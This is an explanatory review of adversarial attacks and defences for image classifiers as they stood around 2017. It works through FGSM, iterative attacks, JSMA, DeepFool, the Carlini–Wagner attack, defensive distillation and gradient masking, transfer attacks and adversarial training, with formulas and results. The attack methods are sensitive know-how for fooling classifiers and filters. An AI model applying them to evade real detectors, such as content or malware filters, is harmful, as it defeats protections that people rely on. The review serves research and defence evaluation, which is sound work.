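# Adversarial attacks and defences for image classifiers in 2017: where the balance stood

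## What an adversarial example is and how attackers find one

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered or designed so that a machine-learning model makes a mistake on it. In the best-known examples, the attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a program that normally recognises such pictures well gives the altered copy a wrong label, often with high confidence. Researchers had fooled spam filters in a similar way by 2004, and in 2013 they found the same weakness in neural networks that recognise images. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) counted more than 150 papers on the subject from the previous two years. In December 2016, Papernot and Goodfellow wrote in *Breaking things is easy* that they knew many ways of attacking machine-learning models and "very few ways of defending", and hoped for better defences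 by December 2017.

### Classifier, loss and gradient

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. In a neural network, layers of simple arithmetic turn the pixels into one score per label, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_k$ into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which add up to 1. The classifier picks the label with the highest probability.

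Training requires a number for how wrong the network is on a given image, the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label $y$ of image $x$:

$$J(x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

A network's loss on an image is about 0.01 when it gives the correct label a probability of 99%, and about 4.6 when it gives that label 1%. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, which is how fast the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and then shifts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The same calculation, called backpropagation, yields the gradient with respect to the pixels with little extra computation. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

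Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy produced the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They took a photograph of a panda and raised or lowered every pixel value by the same tiny amount, following the sign of the gradient. GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier, had labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology overview that reprints the picture. The change measured 0.007 on GoogLeNet's internal scale, or roughly one brightness step of an ordinary 8-bit image (1/255, or 0.004, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1). *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that the change was too small to store in a standard 8-bit PNG file.

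Most experiments of the period used one of three public collections of images:

- MNIST holds grey images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes.
- CIFAR-10 holds small colour images, also in ten classes.
- ImageNet holds large photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them breeds of dog.

MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them after changes that would ruin a photograph. Perturbation budgets are therefore much larger for MNIST than for ImageNet, and an attack's success rate on one is a poor predictor of its success rate on the other.

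The meaning of "adversarial example" has broadened. Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term in 2013, first used it for images with imperceptible changes. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) uses it for any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, however large the change and whether or not the attempt succeeds. Counting failed attempts is useful because otherwise every model's error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition.

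### Distances, budgets and kinds of attacker

An attacker with no limits could replace the panda with a picture of a gibbon. Experimenters therefore set a perturbation budget, ε, and accept an altered image $x'$ only if its distance from the original $x$ is at most ε. Three distances were in common use. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, they have the following values for two changes to an MNIST digit.

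| Distance | What it measures | One pixel turned from black to white | All 784 pixels moved by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of pixels changed | 1 | 784 |
| L2 | Square root of the sum of the squared changes | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| L∞ | Largest change to any one pixel | 1.0 | 0.031 |

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) acknowledged that none of these distance measures matches human vision perfectly, but the choice between them matters. Goodfellow argued for L∞ with an example from MNIST. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel leaves a handwritten 4 recognisable but moves it an L2 distance of 4.8. If the 1s are left out, the closest pair of different digits in the dataset, a 4 and a 9, are only 2.83 apart. An L2 limit large enough to allow the noise would therefore also let an attacker turn one digit into another. Under L∞, the noise measures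 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits are 0.76 apart, so a limit can allow the noise while ruling out a change that large.

Real attackers seldom face a limit of this kind. Someone trying to get a banned image past a filter does not care whether each pixel changes by less than 8/255. Goodfellow called the small-perturbation contest a toy game for basic research. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) conceded that it is a highly limited model of real threats, but defended it on the grounds that a classifier that fails even under this limit will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom.

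The budget is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, what they know and what they want to achieve. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen label. An intruder trying to get past a face-recognition lock needs a targeted attack, because being mistaken for another stranger won't open it. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights but may be able to send the model images and see its outputs. Papers used these terms inconsistently. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, called an attack white-box if the attacker had some information about the model or its training data, and "black-box" covered anything from unlimited queries to none.

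Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. The assumption comes from cryptography, where the method is public and only a key stays secret. A defender may also keep something secret, such as new random numbers for each image, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the model.

### From spam filters to photographs

Early work on adversarial examples dealt with text. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, showed that a spammer could get past a linear filter by disguising a few incriminating words and adding a few innocent ones. Such a filter adds up a weight for each word. Some researchers then hoped that non-linear classifiers would resist better. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack had beaten a non-linear detector of malicious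 PDF files in only 0.025% of cases, and they attributed this to the detector's non-linearity. Biggio and Roli argue instead that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this one.

Šrndić and Laskov were also among the co-authors of the paper that undid the hope. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a conference paper of 2013 that they posted online in 2017, let the gradient choose the changes. Their attack takes a classifier's score for "malicious", $g(x)$, and lowers it step by step while keeping the file within a set distance of the original:

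$$\min_{x} \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

Whenever a step leaves the allowed region, the algorithm moves the point back to the region's edge. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get a malicious PDF past a linear classifier, and the method worked on non-linear classifiers too. The paper also contains an early adversarial image, an MNIST 3 that a classifier labelled as a 7.

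Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the same phenomenon while studying what image networks had learned, and reported it in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected the object or its background to change visibly. The changes they found were almost invisible. They altered a series of unrelated photographs so that AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier, labelled every one an ostrich.

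They also compared adversarial changes with random noise. When noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 made MNIST digits hardly readable, the networks still classified about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Testing with random noise would therefore not have revealed how vulnerable the networks were to small, deliberate changes.

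The two starting points left a lasting difference in method. Szegedy's group looked for the smallest change that flips the label, which is a good way to study how sensitive a network is. Biggio and Roli object that a real attacker has no reason to minimise the change and will make it as large as allowed, so that the mistake is as certain as possible. They argue that researchers should test a defence over a range of limits on the size of the change and plot its accuracy against the limit.

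### Three ways to compute the change

Szegedy's group wrote the search as an optimisation problem. Given an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, find the smallest perturbation $r$ for which the classifier answers $l$, with every pixel of $x + r$ still between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they solved an easier problem:

$$\min_{r} \; c\,\lVert r \rVert_2 + J(x + r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

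Here $m$ is the number of pixel values. The second term is small when the network assigns high probability to the wrong label, and the constant $c$ sets how heavily the attack penalises distance from the original image. Raising $c$ makes the change smaller, but raising it too far can leave the label unflipped, so the attack tries a series of values and keeps the smallest change that succeeds. The attack is called L-BFGS after the standard optimisation routine it uses.

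Such a search is not guaranteed to find the smallest change that fools a neural network. In *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) suggest that this hardly hinders attackers, because a point can fool the model without being the best possible solution. The main drawback was that the search needed many gradient computations for each image. The Carlini–Wagner attack of 2016 still searched for the smallest change but replaced the loss with one on the logits.

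The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced with the panda, needs one gradient. It treats the loss as if it were a straight-line function of the pixels near $x$, so that a perturbation $\eta$ raises it by $\eta \cdot \nabla_x J$. If no pixel may move by more than ε, the largest possible rise comes from moving every pixel by exactly ε, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative:

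$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the chosen label and changes the plus to a minus. On MNIST with ε = 0.25 (about 64/255), FGSM gave a simple linear classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A stronger model, a maxout neural network, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

One step in a straight line overshoots when the loss curves. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each:

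$$x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\big\}, \qquad x_0 = x$$

The clipping function keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid range. Kurakin's group used steps of α = 1/255, with 20 steps for a budget of 16/255. Later researchers call close variants of this method projected gradient descent (PGD), which also became a way to train models.

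On all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the single-step attack (FGSM) roughly halved the accuracy of Inception v3, another Google classifier, at the smallest budget tested, 2/255. Raising the budget had almost no further effect until about 32/255. Accuracy fell close to zero only near 128/255, where people could no longer recognise the pictures either. The iterative attack did more damage at every budget below 48/255 and left the images recognisable, so resisting FGSM is only weak evidence that a defence works. For ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues also aimed at the label to which the network gave the lowest probability, because an untargeted attack often only swaps similar classes, such as one breed of sled dog for another.

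### Why tiny changes add up

Szegedy's group guessed that the high non-linearity of networks creates rare, scattered pockets of adversarial examples between ordinary images. Goodfellow and colleagues instead proposed that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, whose output can change greatly when many inputs each change slightly.

Suppose a linear model has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and outputs the logit for the correct one of two classes. For some image the logit is +1, which means a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. The attacker may change each input by up to 0.02, about 5/255. Lowering the inputs with positive weights and raising those with negative weights by this amount reduces the logit by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 per input, or 2.0 in total. The logit drops to −1, the probability of the correct class drops to 27%, and the model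 picks the wrong class.

If the attacker picks the directions at random instead, most of the moves cancel. The typical shift is 0.002 × √1,000, or about 0.06, which leaves the probability between 72% and 74%. In general, with $n$ inputs and an average weight of size $m$, the worst-case shift is $\varepsilon m n$, whereas a random shift grows only with the square root of $n$. The deliberate change is about 32 times as strong as the random one at 1,000 inputs and about 316 times as strong at 100,000, so the gap is large for photographs, which have many inputs.

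Several results fitted this account. The error rate of a linear model that distinguished 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25. Radial basis function networks, which respond only close to learned reference points and are far from linear, had an error rate of 55.4%, but their average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. Averaging twelve maxout networks should have helped if each had its own weaknesses, but the error rate was still 91.1%.

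Later evidence counts against the strict form of the theory. Many modern networks are piecewise linear, made of flat facets that meet at creases, and the strict form assumes that an image and its adversarial copy lie on the same facet. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that the FGSM direction crosses more creases than a random direction does. A looser version could still hold, since small effects still add up if neighbouring facets slope roughly the same way. The arithmetic for linear models is sound either way, but the theory remained in dispute as a full explanation of deep networks.

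### When the gradient disappears

All three attacks follow a gradient, but hiding the gradient from the attacker fails as a defence. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) explains why with a thought experiment. If a classifier reports "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat", a tiny change to the picture changes those percentages slightly, so the attacker can tell which changes make "cat" more likely. If the classifier reports only its top label, "airplane", a tiny change almost never changes the answer, so the gradient is zero and FGSM has nothing to follow. But the classifier still labels as a cat every picture it labelled as a cat before, so all its mistakes remain.

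This is gradient masking, in which a defence hides useful gradients but the misclassified inputs remain. It can arise unintentionally. In the PDF experiments of 2013, neural networks at first looked much more robust than the other classifiers. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions in the networks' output, where the gradient was close to zero and the attack stopped after a few steps. When they added a term that drew the attack towards typical harmless files, it had a direction to follow again, and the networks' apparent advantage shrank.

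Attackers can also get around a defence by using transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool another. Szegedy and colleagues had already observed this between networks trained on different images. The attacker trains a substitute model that imitates the defended one but has ordinary gradients, creates adversarial examples for the substitute, and submits them to the defended model.

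Both workarounds require the attacker to know or guess what the defence does. An attack designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces is called an adaptive attack. Such attacks matter because the outcome depends on who moves first. Goodfellow observed that if the attacker has to move first, the defender can train on the attack and usually wins, but if the defender moves first and the attacker can respond, defence becomes extremely difficult. An off-the-shelf attack may fail against a new defence only because it was designed with older defences in mind, so Carlini and colleagues regard tests with non-adaptive attacks as having very limited value.

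By 2020 adaptive attacks had become the standard test, though researchers often carried them out badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences whose creators had tried to test them with adaptive attacks, and no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen.

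## Defensive distillation and the Carlini–Wagner attack

Defensive distillation is a way of training a neural network to make adversarial examples harder to compute. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues reported in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) that it cut the success rate of one attack on MNIST from 95.89% to 0.45%, with little loss of accuracy. They presented the paper at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2016. In August 2016 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, of the University of California, Berkeley, posted an attack that fooled distilled networks on every image they tried. They presented it at the same conference in May 2017.

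### Two networks and a temperature

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had devised distillation to compress a large network into a smaller one, which learns from the large network's probabilities instead of the bare labels. Papernot's group wanted robustness, not compression, so they gave both networks the same architecture. The softmax in each has an extra constant $T$, the temperature, which divides every logit:

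$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature flattens the probabilities. If a network with two classes produces logits of 6 and 0, the probabilities are 99.75% and 0.25% at $T = 1$, but 51.5% and 48.5% at $T = 100$. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run every training image through this network at the same temperature and record the probabilities. They become the image's new "soft" label.
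3. Train a second network on the soft labels, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues expected soft labels to help because they carry information about how classes resemble each other. A badly written 7 that looks like a 1 might have the soft label "60% seven, 40% one". Training on the hard label "seven" pushes the network towards full confidence even though the image is ambiguous. They argued that a network trained on soft labels would fit individual training images less tightly, and that its output would change more gradually near them.

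They also had an argument from calculus. If $s_i$ is the slope of logit $z_i$ with respect to a given pixel, the slope of the probability $p_i$ with respect to the same pixel is

$$\frac{1}{T}\, p_i \Big( s_i - \sum_l p_l\, s_l \Big)$$

For fixed logits, a higher temperature reduces the slope, so a small change to the image has less effect on the output. Step 4 removes the factor $1/T$, but Papernot's group believed that the trained weights would keep the lower sensitivity. They offered this as an intuition that still needed formal analysis. Its weak point is that it assumes fixed logits, which training can change.

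Papernot and colleagues acknowledged another gap in the theory. The second network's loss is lowest when it gives the same probabilities as the first, so perfect training would make it reproduce the first network exactly. Any gain in robustness therefore had to come from imperfect training.

### The attacks it stopped

Papernot's group tested the defence with their own attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which they had introduced in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). Whereas FGSM moves every pixel slightly, JSMA changes a few pixels as far as they will go, so it keeps the L0 distance small. To reach a target label $t$, it computes two numbers for every pair of pixels $(p, q)$, where $Z_j$ is the logit of class $j$:

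$$\alpha = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial Z_j}{\partial x_i}$$

Here α estimates how much brightening the two pixels would raise the target's logit, and β estimates the combined effect on all the other logits. Among the pairs with positive α and negative β, the attack picks the one with the largest product $-\alpha\beta$, turns both pixels fully white and recomputes α and β. The attack stops when the network gives the target label or after changing 112 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels.

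The attack works with pairs of pixels because few single pixels meet both conditions. A pixel with slopes of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes fails, and so does one with slopes of −0.5 and −6. Together they pass, because their slopes add up to α = 4.5 and β = −5.9.

The limit of 112 pixels is based on an experiment with people recruited online. They correctly identified 95.3% of unaltered digits and about 90% of digits with up to 112 of their 784 pixels changed, but only 71% when more were changed. Within this limit, JSMA made an ordinary MNIST network output the chosen label in 97.1% of 270,000 attempts. The successful attempts changed 32 pixels on average.

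Papernot and colleagues attacked distilled networks using 100 test images from each dataset, altering each image to try to make the network assign it to each of the nine wrong classes in turn. The attack's success rate fell steeply as the distillation temperature rose.

| Temperature in training | JSMA success on MNIST | JSMA success on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
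| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on unaltered images never fell by more than about 1.4 percentage points. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) added a test with FGSM on MNIST. With ε = 0.3 (about 77/255), the attack fooled an ordinary network on 88.03% of images and a network distilled at temperature 100 on fewer than 1.5%.

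Papernot's group had also predicted in the original paper that the defence would not start an arms race. They argued that existing attacks were meant to be close to optimal against any model, and that an attacker who knew about the distillation would have no clear way to exploit it.

### Why those attacks failed

The prediction failed within months. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (July 2016), Carlini and Wagner traced JSMA's failure to the size of the logits. During training, the softmax divides the logits by 100, but the loss still favours confident answers, so the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger. Step 4 then removes the division and leaves the large logits in place. On average, the absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in one distilled at temperature 100.

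A two-class example shows the effect on the gradient. If the logits are 6 apart, the less likely class has a probability $p$ of about 0.0025. The slope of that probability with respect to the gap has size $p(1-p)$, also about 0.0025, which is small but large enough for an attack to follow. Distillation at temperature 100 turns the gap of 6 into 600, and the probability falls to about $e^{-600}$, or $10^{-261}$. The smallest positive number that the usual 32-bit format can hold is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores the probability as zero, and the slope becomes zero too.

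Papernot and colleagues had noticed the vanishing gradients and taken them as a sign of success. At temperature 100, the average gradient was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network. But multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 does not change which one is largest, so the network still gives every image the same label and has exactly the same adversarial examples. To the extent that distillation merely enlarges the logits, it only masks the gradients.

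JSMA as first published computed its gradients from the logits, which would have avoided the rounding problem, but Papernot's group told Carlini and Wagner that it had used the softmax output when attacking distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner found that the logit version also fails, because it treats a change in any logit as equally important. Moving a very unlikely class from −100 to −90 has no practical effect on the output, while moving the leading class from 10 to 0 may change the label. The attack can therefore reject a useful pixel because changing it also raises the logit of a class that has no chance of being predicted. Larger logits make these irrelevant changes larger.

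Carlini and Wagner repaired the JSMA with a few small changes. They divided the logits by $T$ before the softmax, used the gradients of the resulting probabilities, and simplified the selection rule so that it worked on single pixels. The modified attack reached its target on 96.4% of images from the distilled MNIST network, changing 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. Because they had tuned the attack for the distilled network, these figures do not show that distillation makes a network weaker, but they do show that it provides little of the protection claimed for it.

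Dividing the logits by $T$ also restores the L-BFGS attack but not FGSM, which still mostly fails against distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why. Rounding to zero therefore does not fully explain how distillation affects a network.

### Building the Carlini–Wagner attack

The modified JSMA relied on knowing the temperature. In the August 2016 paper, Carlini and Wagner designed an attack that does not use it. Like Szegedy's group, they wanted the smallest change δ that gives image $x$ the label $t$:

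$$\min_{\delta} \; \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) = t, \quad x + \delta \in [0,1]^n$$

Here $C$ is the label that the classifier returns and $n$ is the number of pixel values. Gradient methods cannot handle the first condition directly, because a label jumps from one value to another. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a smoother function $f$ that is zero or negative exactly when the classifier answers $t$, and added it to the quantity to minimise:

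$$\min_{\delta} \; \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c \, f(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + \delta \in [0,1]^n$$

Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for $f$, including the cross-entropy loss that earlier attacks had used. With randomly chosen targets on MNIST, cross-entropy always succeeded, but the average L2 change was 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the best function based on logits. Three functions based on probabilities succeeded only 44% to 55% of the time.

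Probabilities work poorly in the attack's loss because they change unevenly. Along a straight line from an image to its adversarial copy, the target's logit rises at a nearly constant rate, while its probability stays close to zero for most of the way and then rises sharply. For one of the losses, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the adversarial example. A value of $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore about half a million times too large near its end, and the attack overshoots because the distance term has little effect.

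The function they chose compares logits:

$$f(x') = \max\Big( \max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t, \; -\kappa \Big)$$

The inner difference is the largest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. With κ = 0, the function falls to zero once the target's logit equals the largest of the others, and from then on the search only has to reduce the distance from the original image. A positive κ makes the attack continue until the target's logit is larger by κ, which produces an adversarial example that the network misclassifies with high confidence. While the target's logit is smaller, the slope of $f$ is +1 for the largest other logit and −1 for the target's. These slopes are the same whether the gap is 6 or 600, so the rounding that stopped the older attacks does not affect this one.

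The attack must also keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Clipping the image after each step interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. If the clipping is part of the objective instead, a pixel can get stuck beyond the limit, where its slope is zero. Carlini and Wagner avoided both problems with a change of variables. They wrote the altered image as

$$x' = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w) + 1\big)$$

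and searched over $w$. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, any value of $w$ gives a valid pixel. The complete L2 attack is

$$\min_{w} \; \big\lVert \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1) - x \big\rVert_2^2 + c \, f\big(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)\big)$$

The constant $c$ sets how much weight the attack gives to producing the wrong label relative to keeping the change small. On MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely produced an adversarial example, while values above 1 always did but changed the image more than necessary. The attack uses binary search to look for the smallest $c$ that works. In the comparison of loss functions, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of this search per image, with 10,000 gradient steps in each. They also started the attack from several random points near the original image to reduce the chance of settling on a poor solution.

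Finally, Carlini and Wagner rounded every pixel to one of the 256 levels an image file can store, a step most earlier researchers had ignored. Rounding matters more for a stronger attack because it can undo very small changes. When rounding undid the attack, a search that altered one pixel at a time always restored the wrong label.

### Other distances and older attacks

The L0 version uses the L2 attack to find pixels that don't need to change. At first, every pixel can change. After each successful run, it multiplies each pixel's change by the slope of $f$ at that pixel to estimate how much the pixel contributed, then permanently fixes the least useful pixel at its original value. It stops when the L2 attack can no longer succeed with the remaining pixels. JSMA works in the opposite direction, starting with no changed pixels and adding more.

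For L∞, minimising the largest change directly works badly. The penalty falls on only one pixel at a time, so the search reduces that pixel while another one grows, and then swings back. Carlini and Wagner penalised every change above a threshold τ instead:

$$\min_{\delta} \; c\, f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \max(\delta_i - \tau, 0)$$

The threshold starts at 1 and drops by 10% each time the attack gets all changes below it. The attack stops when it can no longer get them all below the threshold.

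The main rival under L2 was DeepFool, an untargeted attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*. It uses the fact that the smallest change is easy to compute for a linear classifier. If the sign of $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$ decides between two classes, the shortest way to the boundary is

$$r = -\frac{g(x)}{\lVert w \rVert_2^2}\, w$$

DeepFool approximates the network by a linear classifier at the current image, steps to the nearest boundary, and repeats until the label changes, usually within three rounds. On GoogLeNet, it changed images by an average of 0.19% of their L2 norm, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. It took 0.8 seconds per image, ten times as long as FGSM. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found that, on the smaller networks, DeepFool made slightly smaller changes than L-BFGS in a small fraction of the time.

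Carlini and Wagner compared their attacks with DeepFool and JSMA on ordinary networks. DeepFool accepts any wrong label, so for that comparison they used the easiest of the nine target labels for each image. Their average L2 change was 1.36 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.11 and 0.85 for DeepFool. With random targets on MNIST, their L0 attack changed 16 pixels, while the original JSMA changed 56. JSMA could not run on Inception v3 because checking every pair of values in an ImageNet photograph would take about $2^{36}$ operations per step.

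The advantage was much smaller under L∞. With random targets on CIFAR-10, the new attack changed images by an average of 0.013 (3.3/255), against 0.014 (3.6/255) for Kurakin's iterative method. The new L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than their predecessors, but no attack took more than a few minutes per image, which would hardly hinder someone who needs only one adversarial example.

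### Results on distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the defence on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at temperature 100, the setting that had worked best for Papernot's group. All three attacks succeeded on 100% of the images. The table gives the average change to the images when the target class was chosen at random.

| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
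|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 (41/255) | 0.18 (46/255) | 0.013 (3.3/255) | 0.023 (5.9/255) |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the L2 change nearly doubled. But an L2 change of 0.60, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, is less than 3/255 per value, so the attacker can still easily hide it.

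The temperature experiment is stronger evidence. Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA succeeded less often as the temperature rose, as Papernot's group had found, but the average distance between the original images and the adversarial examples found by the new L2 attack was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05).

Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients. They made high-confidence adversarial examples for an ordinary MNIST network by raising κ, the attack's confidence parameter, and tested them on a second network. When both networks were ordinary and each was trained on half of the data, nearly all the examples transferred once κ reached about 20. Distillation made transfer harder, but the examples still transferred to a distilled network once κ reached 40.

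Carlini and Wagner recommended attacking any new defence directly with a strong method and checking whether high-confidence adversarial examples from an undefended model transfer to it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), they adapted the loss function to defeat ten detectors of adversarial images. By 2018 designers routinely tested defences against iterative attacks of this kind, though some new defences hid their gradients in other ways.

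### The reply from the defence's authors

Papernot's group also found a way around their own defence. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), they trained an undistilled substitute to imitate a distilled MNIST network and ran FGSM on the substitute. The resulting images fooled the distilled network at every temperature they tried, although running FGSM directly on that network failed. By November 2016 Papernot and colleagues had concluded that attackers could use a substitute to get around any defence that relies on gradient masking.

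In May 2017 Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, proposed a new version that keeps the temperature at 1 throughout. The first network now supplies a measure of its own uncertainty. It processes each training image 20 times, with a random selection of neurons switched off each time, and the uncertainty is the variance of the logits across these runs. The second network has an extra "outlier" class for suspicious inputs. Its training labels divide the probability between the correct digit and the outlier class:

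$$k_{\text{outlier}}(x) = \alpha \, \frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}}, \qquad k_{\text{correct}}(x) = 1 - k_{\text{outlier}}(x)$$

Here σ is the uncertainty and α (unrelated to the α in JSMA) sets its weight. With α = 0.9, an image with half the maximum uncertainty gets a label of 55% for its digit and 45% for "outlier". A further penalty in the training loss targets very small perturbations.

On MNIST, the new network classified 97.28% of unaltered digits correctly, compared with 98.41% for an undefended one. It recovered the right digit or flagged the input for a large share of FGSM-type and JSMA examples with an L2 change below 4. Changes above about 5 began to alter the digit itself. Examples transferred from other models succeeded about as often as direct attacks, which suggests that the new version relied less on gradient masking. Papernot and McDaniel called the evaluation preliminary.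 It covered one dataset and three existing attacks. One of these, an optimisation attack taken from Carlini and Wagner, could still evade the defence when κ was between 2 and 2.5.

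## Training against one-step attacks on ImageNet

Adversarial training is a more direct defence than distillation. The defender attacks the network during training, adds the altered images to the training data with their correct labels, and generates new ones as the weights change. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried this with FGSM on MNIST in 2014. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) applied the method to ImageNet. The trained network resisted one-step attacks almost completely but had little resistance to many-step attacks.

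### The cost of attacking during training

Ordinary training takes one forward pass per image to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Each step of an attack needs another forward and backward pass. If half of the training images are adversarial, a one-step attack adds about 50% to the computation, while a 20-step attack multiplies it by about 11.

The computation required was a serious obstacle on ImageNet. Kurakin's group used 50 machines even to train against a one-step attack. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) later trained an ImageNet network against a many-step attack, and the training took about six days on 53 graphics processors.

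### How Kurakin's group trained Inception v3

Each machine worked through the training data in batches of 32 images. For every batch, the program computed adversarial versions of 16 images, using the network's current weights, and put them in place of the originals. The loss for a batch of $m$ images, $k$ of them adversarial, was

$$\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\Big(\sum_{\text{clean}} J(x_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_{\text{adversarial}} J(x_i', y_i)\Big)$$

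With $m = 32$, $k = 16$ and $\lambda = 0.3$, the adversarial half of the batch carried about 23% of the total weight. Kurakin and colleagues found that mixing clean and adversarial images was important for networks that use batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using their average and spread over the batch. Making all 32 images adversarial lowered accuracy on clean images from 77.6% to 76.3% and did not significantly improve robustness.

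They also varied ε, the size of the change, because a network trained with a single value became robust only to that value. They drew a new ε for each image, between 0 and 16/255 (0.063), with small values more likely than large ones.

The attack itself was the targeted version of FGSM, aimed at the label that the network considered least likely.

Training lowered accuracy on unaltered images only slightly, from 78.4% to 77.6%. The table shows accuracy on altered images from the validation set. The many-step attacks are versions of the group's own iterative method.

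| Attack | Training | ε = 2/255 (0.008) | 4/255 (0.016) | 8/255 (0.031) | 16/255 (0.063) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely label | Ordinary | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One step, least likely label | Adversarial | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
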